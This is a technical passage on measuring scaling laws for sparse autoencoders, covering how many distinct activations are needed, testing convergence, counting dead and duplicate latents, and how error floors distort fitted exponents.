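Storing activations is expensive. One activation from Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 KiB, so 1.28 billion of them fill 9.5 TiB. Many groups therefore train on the same stored activations several times. Token budgets include these repeats, so a long training run can still include too few distinct activations.

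Repeating data gives the optimiser more chances to fit the features in the stored set, but it can't add features that are missing from it. If tokens were independent, a feature present on one token in 10 million would be missing from 90 percent of sets of 1 million activations and from 2 percent of sets of 40 million. Neighbouring tokens in a text are related, so real sets probably need to be larger.

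Koriagin and colleagues looked for the smallest set that gave an explained variance within 0.005 of the best result for the same width and budget:

| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k latents | 8 million | 20 million | 20 million |
| 32k latents | 16 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| 64k latents | 16 million | 80 million | 80 million |
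| 128k latents | 16 million | 80 million | 160 million |

At the largest budget, the number of distinct activations needed doubles each time the dictionary width doubles. The narrowest dictionary could train on its 20 million activations 64 times with little loss, but the widest could train on its 160 million only 8 times. The set sizes tested at each budget differ by factors of two, so the true relation may not be exactly proportional.

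At 32,000 latents and 640 million tokens, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders also needed 40 million distinct activations, as did BatchTopK autoencoders trained on Python code. BatchTopK autoencoders trained on mathematical text needed 80 million.

A short pilot run can badly underestimate how many distinct activations a long run needs. When trained on 128 million tokens, the widest dictionary seemed to need only 16 million distinct activations, a tenth of what it needed when trained on 1.28 billion. The shorter run left so much error from undertraining that more distinct activations made little difference.

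Using one small set for every width bends the curve much as a short budget does. At a budget of 128 million tokens, the FVU was:

| Distinct activations | 16k latents | 32k latents | 64k latents | Apparent exponent, 16k to 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.414 | 0.01 |
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.335 | 0.05 |

With 1 million distinct activations, the dictionary with 64,000 latents did slightly worse than the one with 32,000. Someone who saw only this row might conclude that the layer has no more structure for a wider dictionary to capture.

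A tolerance of 0.005 is reasonable for saving storage but loose for measuring an exponent. At 128 million tokens, doubling the width from 32,000 to 64,000 latents improved explained variance by only 0.004. At 1.28 billion tokens, if the widest dictionary fell short by 0.005 and the others didn't, the exponent over the last doubling would drop from 0.083 to 0.058. With a tolerance of 0.0025, the widest dictionary needed 160 million distinct activations at 640 million tokens, up from 80 million.

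The safest approach is to find how many distinct activations the widest dictionary needs and use that many for every width. For the widths in this experiment, that would take about 1.2 TiB. Researchers who can generate activations as they train can avoid the problem by never repeating any, but they then have to run the subject model for every token.

Changing one quantity at a time can show whether an autoencoder had too little training or too few distinct activations. If training longer on the same set of activations lowers the error, the autoencoder was undertrained. If a larger set lowers the error at the same token budget, the original set had too little variety. Both problems can occur together, and fixing one may reveal the other.

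### Reconstruction can converge before the latents do

Some results suggest that autoencoders need much less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four autoencoder designs on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations from three language models, using each activation once. Autoencoders trained on 25 to 50 million activations usually recovered nearly the same fraction of the subject model's loss as those trained on 500 million.

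Loss recovered is too insensitive to establish convergence for a scaling curve because, as the comparison of error measures showed, it compresses large differences into a few percentage points. Some of these autoencoders were also barely sparse, which made reconstruction easy. With 16,000 latents and the weakest penalty, the ReLU autoencoders still had about 1,300 active latents per token after training on 500 million activations.

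Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the smaller runs learned the same latents as the 500-million run. They paired each latent with a counterpart in the larger run, once by its encoder direction and once by its decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both methods chose the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Activations | BatchTopK, shared latents | ReLU, shared latents |
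|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The steady rise in these percentages shows that more data kept changing the latents after the loss recovered had nearly levelled off. But the percentages don't measure progress towards 100, because earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts also learn substantially different latents.

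Other measures of quality can also be slow to improve. In Gao and colleagues' autoencoder with 16 million latents, features that matched known concepts began to appear only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. A converged error curve is enough to support claims about reconstruction error, but researchers who count features at each width, or compare them between widths, also need to check that the latents have stopped changing.

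### Testing for convergence

People have often judged convergence by looking for a plateau in the training curve. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that loss curves levelled off after just over 1 billion tokens, far below the 20 billion that Bricken and colleagues had used. But the runs it lists lasted only 300,000 or 400,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, or 1.2 to 1.6 billion tokens. That is too little training after the apparent plateau to tell whether a run had converged or was still improving slowly.

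Stopping training when the error improves by less than a fixed amount over some number of tokens has the same problem. Between 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens, Koriagin and colleagues' widest dictionary improved by an average of 0.0014 per 100 million tokens. It would have counted as converged under a rule that required an improvement of at least 0.005 per 100 million.

A better test is to double the budget and measure the total improvement. Suppose that, at a fixed width, the error approaches its limit as

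$$E(T) = E_\infty + D\,T^{-b}.$$

If going from T to 2T tokens lowers the error by Δ, the gap that remains after the doubling is

$$E(2T) - E_\infty = \frac{\Delta}{2^{b}-1}.$$

If b is 1, the remaining gap equals the last improvement. If b is 0.477, as in Koriagin and colleagues' fitted law, the gap is about 2.5 times the last improvement. A small improvement therefore doesn't mean the error is equally close to its limit.

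To choose a tolerance, researchers can start from the accuracy they want in the exponent. Over an eightfold range of widths, an excess error of 2.1 percent at one end shifts the apparent exponent by 0.01. If b is 0.477, the last doubling must then lower the error by no more than about 0.8 percent. Applied to the doubling from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens, the test gives:

| Width | Drop in FVU from doubling the budget | Estimated excess left if b = 1 | Estimated excess left if b = 0.477 |
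|---|---|---|---|
| 16k latents | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 32k latents | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 64k latents | 1.2% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 128k latents | 3.0% | 3.2% | 8.6% |

Of the four dictionaries, only the two narrower ones pass. Subtracting the estimated excess from each error would raise the exponent over the whole range from 0.103 to between 0.12 and 0.14. These corrections are too uncertain to replace longer runs, because each depends on the difference between two single runs and on an assumed value of b.

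Researchers should run the test at the largest width first, because a shared budget is most likely to fail there. They should measure the error on held-out activations, as Koriagin and colleagues did with 1 million tokens. Training error can keep falling when an autoencoder repeats a small set, because it fits that set more closely without getting better at new text. Using the same held-out tokens for both budgets also removes most of the sampling noise from the comparison.

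Learning-rate decay can make an unfinished run look flat. Koriagin and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first tenth of training, then lowered it along a cosine curve to 0.000001. Under that schedule, the last tenth of training accounts for only about 0.3 percent of the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Adam's steps shrink with the learning rate, so the weights can hardly move at the end, however far they are from their best values. When the learning rate decays, testing a doubled budget therefore needs a new run with its own full schedule. An unfinished run continued at its final learning rate would show almost no improvement, so it would wrongly pass the test.

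With a constant learning rate, researchers can continue the existing run. The error can still level off too high if the steps are too large for the weights to settle. To check for this, researchers can halve the rate after the error levels off. If the error then falls by more than the tolerance, the autoencoder had not reached its limit.

Testing whether the widest autoencoder has converged takes a lot of compute. If each autoencoder is twice as wide as the last and the training budget grows as n^0.65, all the narrower autoencoders together use about half as much compute as the widest one. Training the widest again from scratch with twice the budget would then use more compute than the whole original series. If its original run used a constant learning rate, continuing that run instead would use about two thirds as much as the series. Testing the second-widest autoencoder would use less than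 half as much as the series, even with a new run, but it can't show that the widest has converged.

If the widest autoencoder has not converged and there is no compute to train it longer, it is better to leave it out of the fit than to treat its error as converged. Gao and colleagues left out their 16-million-latent autoencoder, but still plotted its best checkpoint alongside the converged curve.

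## Counting dead latents

Even after an autoencoder converges, many of its latents can be dead, meaning that they contribute nothing to any reconstruction. An autoencoder with a million latents, 600,000 of them dead, can therefore do no better than one with 400,000. Scaling curves usually have the full width on the horizontal axis. If the dead share grows with width, the number of working latents grows more slowly than the width, and the fitted exponent comes out too low.

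### How latents die

A latent's encoder weights get a gradient only from tokens on which the latent is active. A latent that is inactive on every token can't improve, and it stays inactive unless changes to other parts of the autoencoder happen to revive it.

Some latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split each latent's starting score into w·μ, which is the same for every token, and w·(x − μ), which varies. Here w is the latent's encoder direction and μ is the mean activation. The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ measures which part dominates, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If γ is large, a latent that points away from μ has a negative score on every token, and ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, a latent can also have positive scores that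 never rank among the k largest. For random starting directions, the dead shares are roughly

$$P_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\mathrm{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is 4.26 for a check on 100,000 tokens. The TopK share includes the latents that ReLU silences.

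Training revives some of these latents. In experiments on artificial data, latents that were dead only because they ranked too low recovered fairly quickly, as the active latents' activations shrank. Latents with negative scores recovered only as the learned offset b_pre approached μ, which was very slow when μ was large. When γ was 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, and Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried. With the same settings, 72 percent of latents died on AlphaFold3, a model of protein structure.

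A sparsity penalty can also kill latents during training. Bricken and colleagues found that most latents in their very wide autoencoders fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Anthropic suggested in February 2024 that these latents never found a useful decoder direction, so training pushed their encoder weights down whenever they fired. Learning rates that are too high can kill latents as well.

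The number of dead latents also varies with the activation site. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) found that attention outputs effectively occupy only about 60 percent of their dimensions, compared with about 90 percent for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and that sites with fewer effective dimensions had more dead latents. A plausible reason is that many latents start with random directions that mostly point where the activations hardly vary, but Wang and colleagues consider the cause unresolved.

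### Why wide dictionaries lose more

A TopK autoencoder with fixed k activates the same number of latents on each input, however wide its dictionary is. With γ = 4 and k = 32, the formula above gives about 560 live latents out of 16,384 at the start, and about 1,700 out of 1,048,576. A dictionary 64 times as wide therefore has only about three times as many latents that can learn. Each latent in a wide dictionary also fires less often on average, so training has fewer chances to move it toward a useful direction.

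Widening the dictionary doesn't solve the problem of dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-8B in which tripling the dictionary at k = 80 raised the dead share from 77.4 to 89.4 percent, so the number of alive latents grew by only 41 percent. These runs used just 50 million tokens, and longer training might have revived some of the dead latents.

### The count depends on the tokens checked

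Researchers can't check every possible input, so they call a latent dead if it stays silent over some number of tokens. If a latent fires independently on a fraction p of tokens, its chance of staying silent over T tokens is about e^(−pT). At k = 32, a latent that fires at the average rate, k/n, would look dead with these probabilities:

| Tokens checked | 65,536 latents | 1,048,576 latents | 16,777,216 latents |
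|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0% | 5% | 83% |
| 256,000 | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| 10 million | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A short check can make the share of dead latents appear to rise with width even when every latent works. Simon and colleagues evaluated on 100,000 examples and showed that their counts had levelled off by then, but most of their dictionaries had only 8,192 latents. Even a sample of 10 million tokens will miss many latents that fire less than once per 10 million tokens, and it will miss more in practice because nearby tokens are related.

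A threshold on the firing rate is worse for a scaling study. Barez and colleagues give 0.01 percent as an example but say the threshold should depend on the setting. The firing rates of all latents add up to k, so at k = 32 at most 320,000 latents can fire on 0.01 percent of tokens or more, and any wider dictionary would have dead latents by definition.

The count also depends on the kind of text sampled. A latent that responds only to Python code looks dead on a sample of news articles. Wide dictionaries probably contain more specialised latents, so a narrow evaluation set would overcount their dead latents the most.

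### Published shares

The best-known figures all use a window of 10 million tokens:

| Autoencoder | Width | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, no remedy | 2 million | up to 90% | as few as 0.2 million |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4, with remedies | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.73 million |
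| | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |
| Anthropic's April 2024 recipe | 131,072 in the runs listed | under 1% | over 129,000 |

Templeton and colleagues used the April 2024 recipe, but the dead share did not stay low when they trained wider dictionaries on a larger model. Anthropic had reported widths in the single-digit millions "without issues", yet about a third of the latents in the 4-million-latent autoencoder on Claude were dead. A low dead share at one width is thus weak evidence that the share will be low at the next.

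### How dead latents lower the exponent

Suppose the error depends on the number of alive latents, m, and that m grows more slowly than the width:

$$L-B=A\,m^{-a}, \qquad m=c\,n^{q}, \qquad q<1.$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$L-B=A\,c^{-a}\,n^{-aq}.$$

An exponent of a per alive latent therefore appears as aq per nominal latent. From the smallest to the largest of Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, the width grew 32-fold but the number of alive latents grew only 11.4-fold, so

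$$q=\frac{\ln 11.4}{\ln 32}=0.70.$$

At that rate, a true exponent of 0.25 would appear as 0.18. The value of q is also 0.70 for each of the two steps separately, though this could be a coincidence, since there are only three autoencoders and the shares are rounded. If q is constant, dead latents change the slope of the line without curving it, which can make the problem hard to spot.

Only a change in the dead share affects the exponent. If 90 percent of latents are dead at every width, m is still proportional to n and q is 1. If s₁ and s₂ are the alive shares at widths n₁ and n₂, then

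$$q=1+\frac{\ln(s_2/s_1)}{\ln(n_2/n_1)}.$$

If the share of dead latents rises from zero to 7 percent as width grows 256-fold, q is 0.99, so the dead share that Gao and colleagues report for their largest autoencoder would hardly matter.

The distortion can also vary with sparsity and site. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B at three widths, and their dead shares give these values of q:

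| Site | Active latents | Dead at 16,384 | Dead at 65,536 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 32 | 27% | 61% | 0.54 |
| Residual stream | 64 | 2% | 19% | 0.86 |
| Residual stream | 128 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Attention output | 32 | 69% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Attention output | 64 | 42% | 67% | 0.58 |
| Attention output | 128 | 15% | 37% | 0.78 |

If the exponent per alive latent were 0.20 in every row, the apparent exponent for the residual stream would rise with k, from 0.11 to 0.17 to 0.20. Someone could mistake this for a law in which error falls faster with width at higher k. Gao and colleagues' joint law for GPT-4 has that pattern, but dead latents probably explain little of it, because their remedies for dead latents left almost none by the end of training.

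### Plotting error against alive latents

Replacing width with the number of alive latents on the horizontal axis would recover the value of a if dead latents were the only problem. But whatever caused them to die may also have made the alive latents worse, and this correction does not remove that effect from the error.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of remedies shows that the alive count alone doesn't determine the error. They trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on attention outputs, with no remedy, with an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents, or with starting directions chosen from those along which the activations vary most:

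| Layer | Remedy | Dead latents | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| 15 | Auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 |
| 15 | Chosen starting directions | 4 | 0.317 |
| 7 | None | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| 7 | Auxiliary loss | 98 | 0.298 |
| 7 | Chosen starting directions | 5,308 | 0.289 |

At layer 15, the two remedies leave almost the same number of latents alive, but the first lowers the error by 3.4 percent and the second by 5.1 percent. At layer 7, the autoencoder with the lowest error has over 5,000 dead latents, while the one with the auxiliary loss has 98. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents revived by the auxiliary loss contribute little to reconstruction.

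Results on a protein model also support this. Simon and colleagues found that an autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 known biological concepts when they subtracted the mean activation first, whereas one with 8,192 latents and no subtraction captured 73. In other runs at the same layer, about three quarters of the latents died without the subtraction. If about three quarters also died in the 8,192-latent autoencoder, the two had about the same number of alive latents, but those in the wider one were less useful.

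The alive count can be too low or too high. If it misses rare latents in wide dictionaries, the correction is too large. Suppose 10 percent of all the latents in Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary were rare rather than dead. Its alive share would be 45 percent and q would be 0.78, so an apparent exponent of 0.14 would correspond to 0.18 per alive latent instead of 0.20. Undertraining makes an undercount more likely, because latents that haven't finished learning may fire too rarely to be counted. The count would be too high if it included the nearly silent latents that Bricken and colleagues found, which are almost useless but would count as alive if they fired even once in the sample.

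The correction also makes no sense for the compute-optimal curve, L(C), because dead latents use compute that the curve should include. For the converged curve, the alive count is a good diagnostic. If the exponent changes substantially when the alive count replaces nominal width, the series needs retraining.

### Duplicate latents

Two alive latents can duplicate each other. Michaud and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by measuring the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. In some autoencoders, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97. In one with 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead over more than 250 million tokens. Many of the alive latents in these pairs responded to single digits or letters.

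Michaud and colleagues have no explanation but wonder whether the autoencoder had covered a curved feature with several latents, until two came so close together that training deactivated one to reduce L0. The duplicates hardly affect the width here, since 100 latents are 0.04 percent of the dictionary, and excluding the dead ones from the count is enough to fix the problem.

Duplicates matter more when both copies stay alive. Replacing a latent that activates with strength z with two identical latents, each at strength z/2, leaves the reconstruction and the L1 penalty unchanged, so an L1 penalty doesn't discourage copies. An L0 penalty does, because it counts both. In a TopK autoencoder, the copies take up two of the k places. Michaud and colleagues found that a meaningful fraction of latents had very similar neighbours in a ReLU autoencoder trained on Inception-v1, an image model. Anthropic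 also says its 2023 recipe often produced many nearly identical latents at large widths.

If the share of copies grows with width, the number of distinct directions grows more slowly than the number of alive latents, which lowers the exponent just as dead latents do. But researchers shouldn't automatically merge similar latents, because neighbouring latents on a curved feature can also have similar directions, and they do reduce the error. It is better to report the number of near-duplicates separately and check whether the members of each pair fire on the same tokens.

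### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is to set each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction at the start. Each latent then adds to the reconstruction along the same direction that activates it, so it is more likely to be useful early on. Gao and colleagues found that this substantially lowered the error. The size of the initial reconstruction can still depend on width. If n latents have decoder directions of length r and about half of them fire at first, the initial reconstruction is about nr²/(2D) times the input, where D is the dimension of the activations. With r = 0.1 and D = 4,096, that factor is 0.16 at 131,072 latents and 20 at 16 million. Anthropic found that the initial error rose with width. Its January 2025 recipe also multiplies the encoder weights by D/n, while Gao and colleagues scale the encoder so that reconstructions start at about the right length.

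A large mean activation can cause latents to die, and starting b_pre at a typical activation prevents this. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, which Gao and colleagues also use. This initialization has no strength to tune, so it is convenient for a scaling series. It still helps when nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, but many latents can stay dead. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction can fix that, but it changes what the squared error measures, so researchers should do it at every width or not at all.

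Another option is to choose the encoder offsets so that latents fire often enough at the start. In Anthropic's 2025 recipe, each latent initially fires on a fraction 10,000/n of tokens, so about 10,000 of the n latents are active on each token, whatever the width. The recipe also adds a small penalty whenever a latent is silent, to push its score back up. Anthropic notes that this penalty's coefficient should be smaller than those of the other loss terms by a factor of the typical firing rate. At fixed sparsity, that rate falls as 1/n, so a coefficient that suits the narrowest dictionary would be 64 times too large for one 64 times as wide.

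Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, trains a fixed number of dead latents (typically 512) to reconstruct the error that the other latents leave. Its weight is typically 1/32, and it adds about 10 percent to the compute. It treats a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, so it also discourages features rarer than that. This threshold equals 76 steps with a batch of 131,072 tokens but more than 2,400 with a batch of 4,096, so using the same threshold with a different batch size changes how many steps pass before a latent counts as dead.

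A fixed number of 512 also covers a smaller share of the dead latents as the dictionary grows. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used 512 for all its runs. Sparser autoencoders took much longer to revive dead latents, especially when they were wide, and some never fully recovered. Width had no measurable effect on the error of the sparser autoencoders, which the study suggests may be due to dead latents. Someone who saw only the error curve could conclude that the weather model had no more features to find.

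Resampling means periodically giving dead latents new weights that point towards badly reconstructed examples. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training their GPT-2 baselines, which ended with about as few dead latents as their TopK autoencoders, or fewer. Resampled latents have to learn from scratch, so wide dictionaries may need more time after the last resampling. If every width uses the same schedule, the widest dictionary could end with many half-trained latents that count as alive.

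Newer methods try to prevent latents from dying. Wang and colleagues combined their choice of starting directions with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that doesn't update latents with no gradient. Ordinary Adam can keep changing a latent's weights after it stops activating, because it averages past gradients. The combination reduced the share of dead latents from 87 percent to below 1 percent at 1 million latents. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports almost no dead latents at 4,000 and 65,000 latents by constraining the weights during training, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

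### One remedy for the whole series

A remedy for dead latents can change the error without changing the number of dead latents. Anthropic's implementation of ghost grads, an earlier relative of AuxK, once had a bug that marked every latent as dead for the first part of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Using a remedy only at the widths with many dead latents can therefore distort the scaling curve, even if the remedy revives them all.

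In Wang and colleagues' results at layer 15, the two remedies for dead latents differ by 1.8 percent in error, though both leave almost no latents dead. If a series used AuxK at the narrow end and chosen starting directions at a width four times as large, the switch alone would add about 0.013 to the apparent exponent. Going from no remedy to chosen starting directions would add 0.037.

Researchers should use the same remedy for dead latents at every width and tune its strength with equal care at each. Keeping the coefficient constant across widths isn't enough, as the penalty on silent latents shows. The best strength gives the lowest error at the target sparsity. Choosing the strength that leaves the fewest dead latents could favour a setting that revives many latents without making them useful.

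Papers should report the alive count for every point on a published curve, along with the remedy used for dead latents and its settings. The count should use the same held-out tokens at every width, drawn from the same mix of text as the training data. Ten million tokens is a reasonable minimum, and doubling the sample should barely change the count at the largest width. Researchers can then fit the exponent twice, once against nominal width and once against the number of alive latents. For an exponent of 0.25, the two fits differ by less than 0.01 only if the alive share at the widest dictionary is at least 85 percent of the share at the narrowest over a 64-fold range of widths, or 95 percent over a fourfold range. If a series fails this test and retraining is too expensive, researchers should leave the widest points out of the fit.

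## Fitting the curve

The fit can be misleading even when every autoencoder in a series has the right sparsity, a well-tuned learning rate, enough training and few dead latents. This is because the measurements often don't determine the floor, and the fitted exponent depends heavily on it.

### Two exponents from one law

Gao and colleagues fitted this joint law to their converged GPT-4 autoencoders:

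$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\log k \,-\, 0.017\log n \,-\, 0.042\log k\,\log n} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\log k}.$$

The first term falls with width and the second is the floor. The version Gao and colleagues published at ICLR 2025 has the same six coefficients. The logarithms must be natural, because with base 10 the law would give an error of 0.83 at k = 32 and 131,072 latents, far above the range of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 that they plot.

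At that width and sparsity, log k is 3.466 and log n is 11.784, so

$$a = 0.017 + 0.042 \times 3.466 = 0.163,$$
$$L - B = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\times 3.466 - 0.1626\times 11.784} = 0.220,$$
$$B = e^{-1.32 - 0.085\times 3.466} = 0.199.$$

The total error is 0.419, and almost half of it is floor. On a log-log plot, the slope at any point is the exponent multiplied by the share of the error that lies above the floor:

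$$-\frac{d\log L}{d\log n} = a\,\frac{L-B}{L} = 0.163\times\frac{0.220}{0.419} = 0.085.$$

The apparent exponent is therefore about half the fitted one, and it keeps shrinking as the dictionary grows:

| Latents, at k = 32 | Part above the floor | Total error | Fitted exponent | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.432 | 0.631 | 0.163 | 0.111 |
| 16,384 | 0.308 | 0.507 | 0.163 | 0.099 |
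| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.419 | 0.163 | 0.085 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.356 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.163 | 0.054 |

Two groups could fit the same autoencoders and report exponents of 0.163 and 0.09 without either making an arithmetic mistake. The first describes how fast the part of the error above the floor shrinks, if the floor is right. The second describes how fast the whole error fell over the measured widths, and it should not be used far outside that range. A straight line on log-log axes through the errors at 16,384 and 131,072 latents predicts an error of 0.268 at 16.8 million, while the law with a floor predicts 0.299.

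The published coefficients have no error bars. Rounding alone makes the part above the floor uncertain by about 5 percent in either direction at this point on the curve.

The floor also seems to be poorly determined. Gao and colleagues fitted the compute-optimal curve for GPT-4 as 0.09 + 0.056·C^(−0.084), where C is a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Unlimited compute allows unlimited width and training, so at equal sparsity this curve should have the same floor as the converged one. But its floor is 0.09, while the joint law's is between 0.16 and 0.20 for every k they plotted, from 32 to 512. At least one of the two fits must have the wrong limit, though both may describe the measured range well.

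### A ceiling above every measurement

The gap between apparent and fitted exponents is wider still in Koriagin and colleagues' law for explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-\beta}.$$

Here D is the width, E∞ is the ceiling (1 minus the floor), and B is the size of the data term. N_eff is the token budget after a discount for repetition. If U distinct activations each repeat R times after their first use, then

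$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R^* = c\,D^{-\gamma}.$$

R* sets how many repeats are still useful. The fit to 96 runs gives E∞ = 0.760, A = 0.328, α = 0.486, B = 0.440, β = 0.477, c = 103.3 and γ = 0.526. These values reproduce the measurements if D is in thousands of latents and N_eff is in millions of tokens. Under this fit, showing 20 million activations 64 times counts as 466 million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and 181 million for the widest.

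The best explained variance in the grid was 0.720, so the ceiling is an extrapolation, and the exponent depends on the ceiling chosen. At the largest budget, a curve through the best results for the narrowest and widest of the four widths has an exponent of 0.47 if the ceiling is 0.76, and it misses the best results for the two middle widths by at most 0.002. If the ceiling is 0.80, the exponent is 0.29 and the curve misses by at most 0.001. These misses are smaller than the full fit's typical error of 0.005, so the four results are consistent with either ceiling.

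The law also has a structural problem. It adds the width term to the data term, so if no activation repeats, every width gains the same amount from a larger budget. The measurements disagree:

| Width | Measured gain in EV from 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens | Gain under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 16k latents | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 32k latents | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| 64k latents | 0.038 | 0.029 |
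| 128k latents | 0.047 | 0.029 |

Wide dictionaries gain more because they need more training. The fitted α averages over budgets at which the wide dictionaries were undertrained to different degrees, so it isn't the exponent of a converged curve.

Koriagin and colleagues compared two versions of the law with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. Letting R* depend on width lowered the AIC by 77.3 compared with a constant R* of 13.7. With 96 points, that means the sum of squared residuals fell by more than half, assuming they used the standard formula for normal errors. This strongly supports the claim that wide dictionaries benefit from fewer repeats, but it is not evidence for the ceiling, because both versions have one.

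Their held-out tests are more informative. They fitted the smallest and largest budgets and predicted the middle one with a typical error of 0.003, which is good, but this test only covers interpolation. They also fitted the three narrower dictionaries and predicted the widest. They report that this worked at 1.28 billion tokens and was less accurate at smaller budgets, where the widest dictionary was undertrained, but they give no error figure. For other layers and subject models, they kept the shape of the curve, refitted its level, and got typical errors below 0.001, but those runs all used one width and so can't test α.

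### What two widths can determine

Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. The two widths available at every layer are 16K and 65K for the 2B model, and 16K and 128K for the 9B model.

Two errors can't determine a curve with three constants. To see how much freedom remains, take the errors that the GPT-4 law gives at k = 50, which are 0.480 at 16,384 latents and 0.390 at 131,072. Each row below passes through both points exactly:

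| Assumed floor | Exponent | Predicted error at 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.316 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.321 |
| 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.327 |
| 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.345 |

Error measurements at two dictionary widths determine the apparent exponent between those widths. If the error floor can't be negative, they also give a lower bound on the fitted exponent and an upper bound on the floor, which must be below the error at the wider dictionary. Any other conclusion about how error depends on width requires further assumptions.

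This is why Zaher and colleagues report only an effective exponent, with no floor, at most layers. They give an identity for how much a floor lowers it. If R(n) is the part of the error above the floor, then

$$a_{\text{apparent}} = a - \frac{1}{\log(n_2/n_1)}\,\log\frac{1+B/R(n_2)}{1+B/R(n_1)}.$$

Omitting the floor lowers the exponent of the GPT-4 law at k = 50 from 0.181 to 0.101. Gemma's exponent, roughly 0.15, is close to GPT-4's 0.181, but the two aren't comparable because only the GPT-4 figure comes from a fit with a floor. Without a floor, GPT-4's exponent over the same widths is about 0.10, which makes Gemma's about 1.5 times as large.

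Adding more values of k doesn't make up for the missing width. Under the law, log L is a straight line in log k at each width if there is no floor, and a floor bends that line. In principle, a six-constant fit could find the floor from this bend. But the estimate would depend entirely on the assumed formula for sparsity, and a bend with any other cause would be mistaken for an effect of the floor.

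Interpolation can make a dataset look larger than it is. There are at least 136 combinations of layer and width, so the 844 autoencoders average about six per combination. For the fits with a floor, Zaher and colleagues interpolated between these to get values at nine sparsities. The interpolation is accurate, with a median R² above 0.99 when they left out one autoencoder at a time and predicted its error from the others. But nine values computed from about six autoencoders contain no more information than the six. If one autoencoder trained badly, every interpolated error near it is too high. A finer grid would shrink the standard errors from an ordinary regression without adding any training runs. All the points at one width also share that width's token budget, so the effect of a problem with that budget doesn't average out across sparsities.

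### A floor at six layers

Zaher and colleagues fitted the full law at the three layers in each model that have at least three widths. In Gemma 2 2B, the exponent at k = 50 was nearly the same at all three layers, between 0.38 and 0.40. When they fitted the law without a floor, the exponent ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. If the fitted floors are right, these layers differ mainly in their floors, and the parts above the floors shrink at almost the same rate.

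Whether the floors are right depends largely on the widest dictionaries. At two of the three layers in the 9B model, the only widths are 16K, 128K and 1 million. Three equally spaced widths determine the floor exactly:

$$B = \frac{L_1L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1+L_3-2L_2}.$$

The denominator is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in L have large effects. In the GPT-4 example, changing only the error at the widest dictionary gives:

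| Error at 1,048,576 latents | Fitted floor | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2% too low | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Correct | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2% too high | 0.25 | 0.23 |

Undertraining the widest dictionary raises the fitted exponent, although it lowers the apparent one. The Gemma Scope dictionaries with 1 million latents may have had too few training tokens, so an excess of 2 percent is quite possible. A learning rate too high for wide dictionaries has the same effect.

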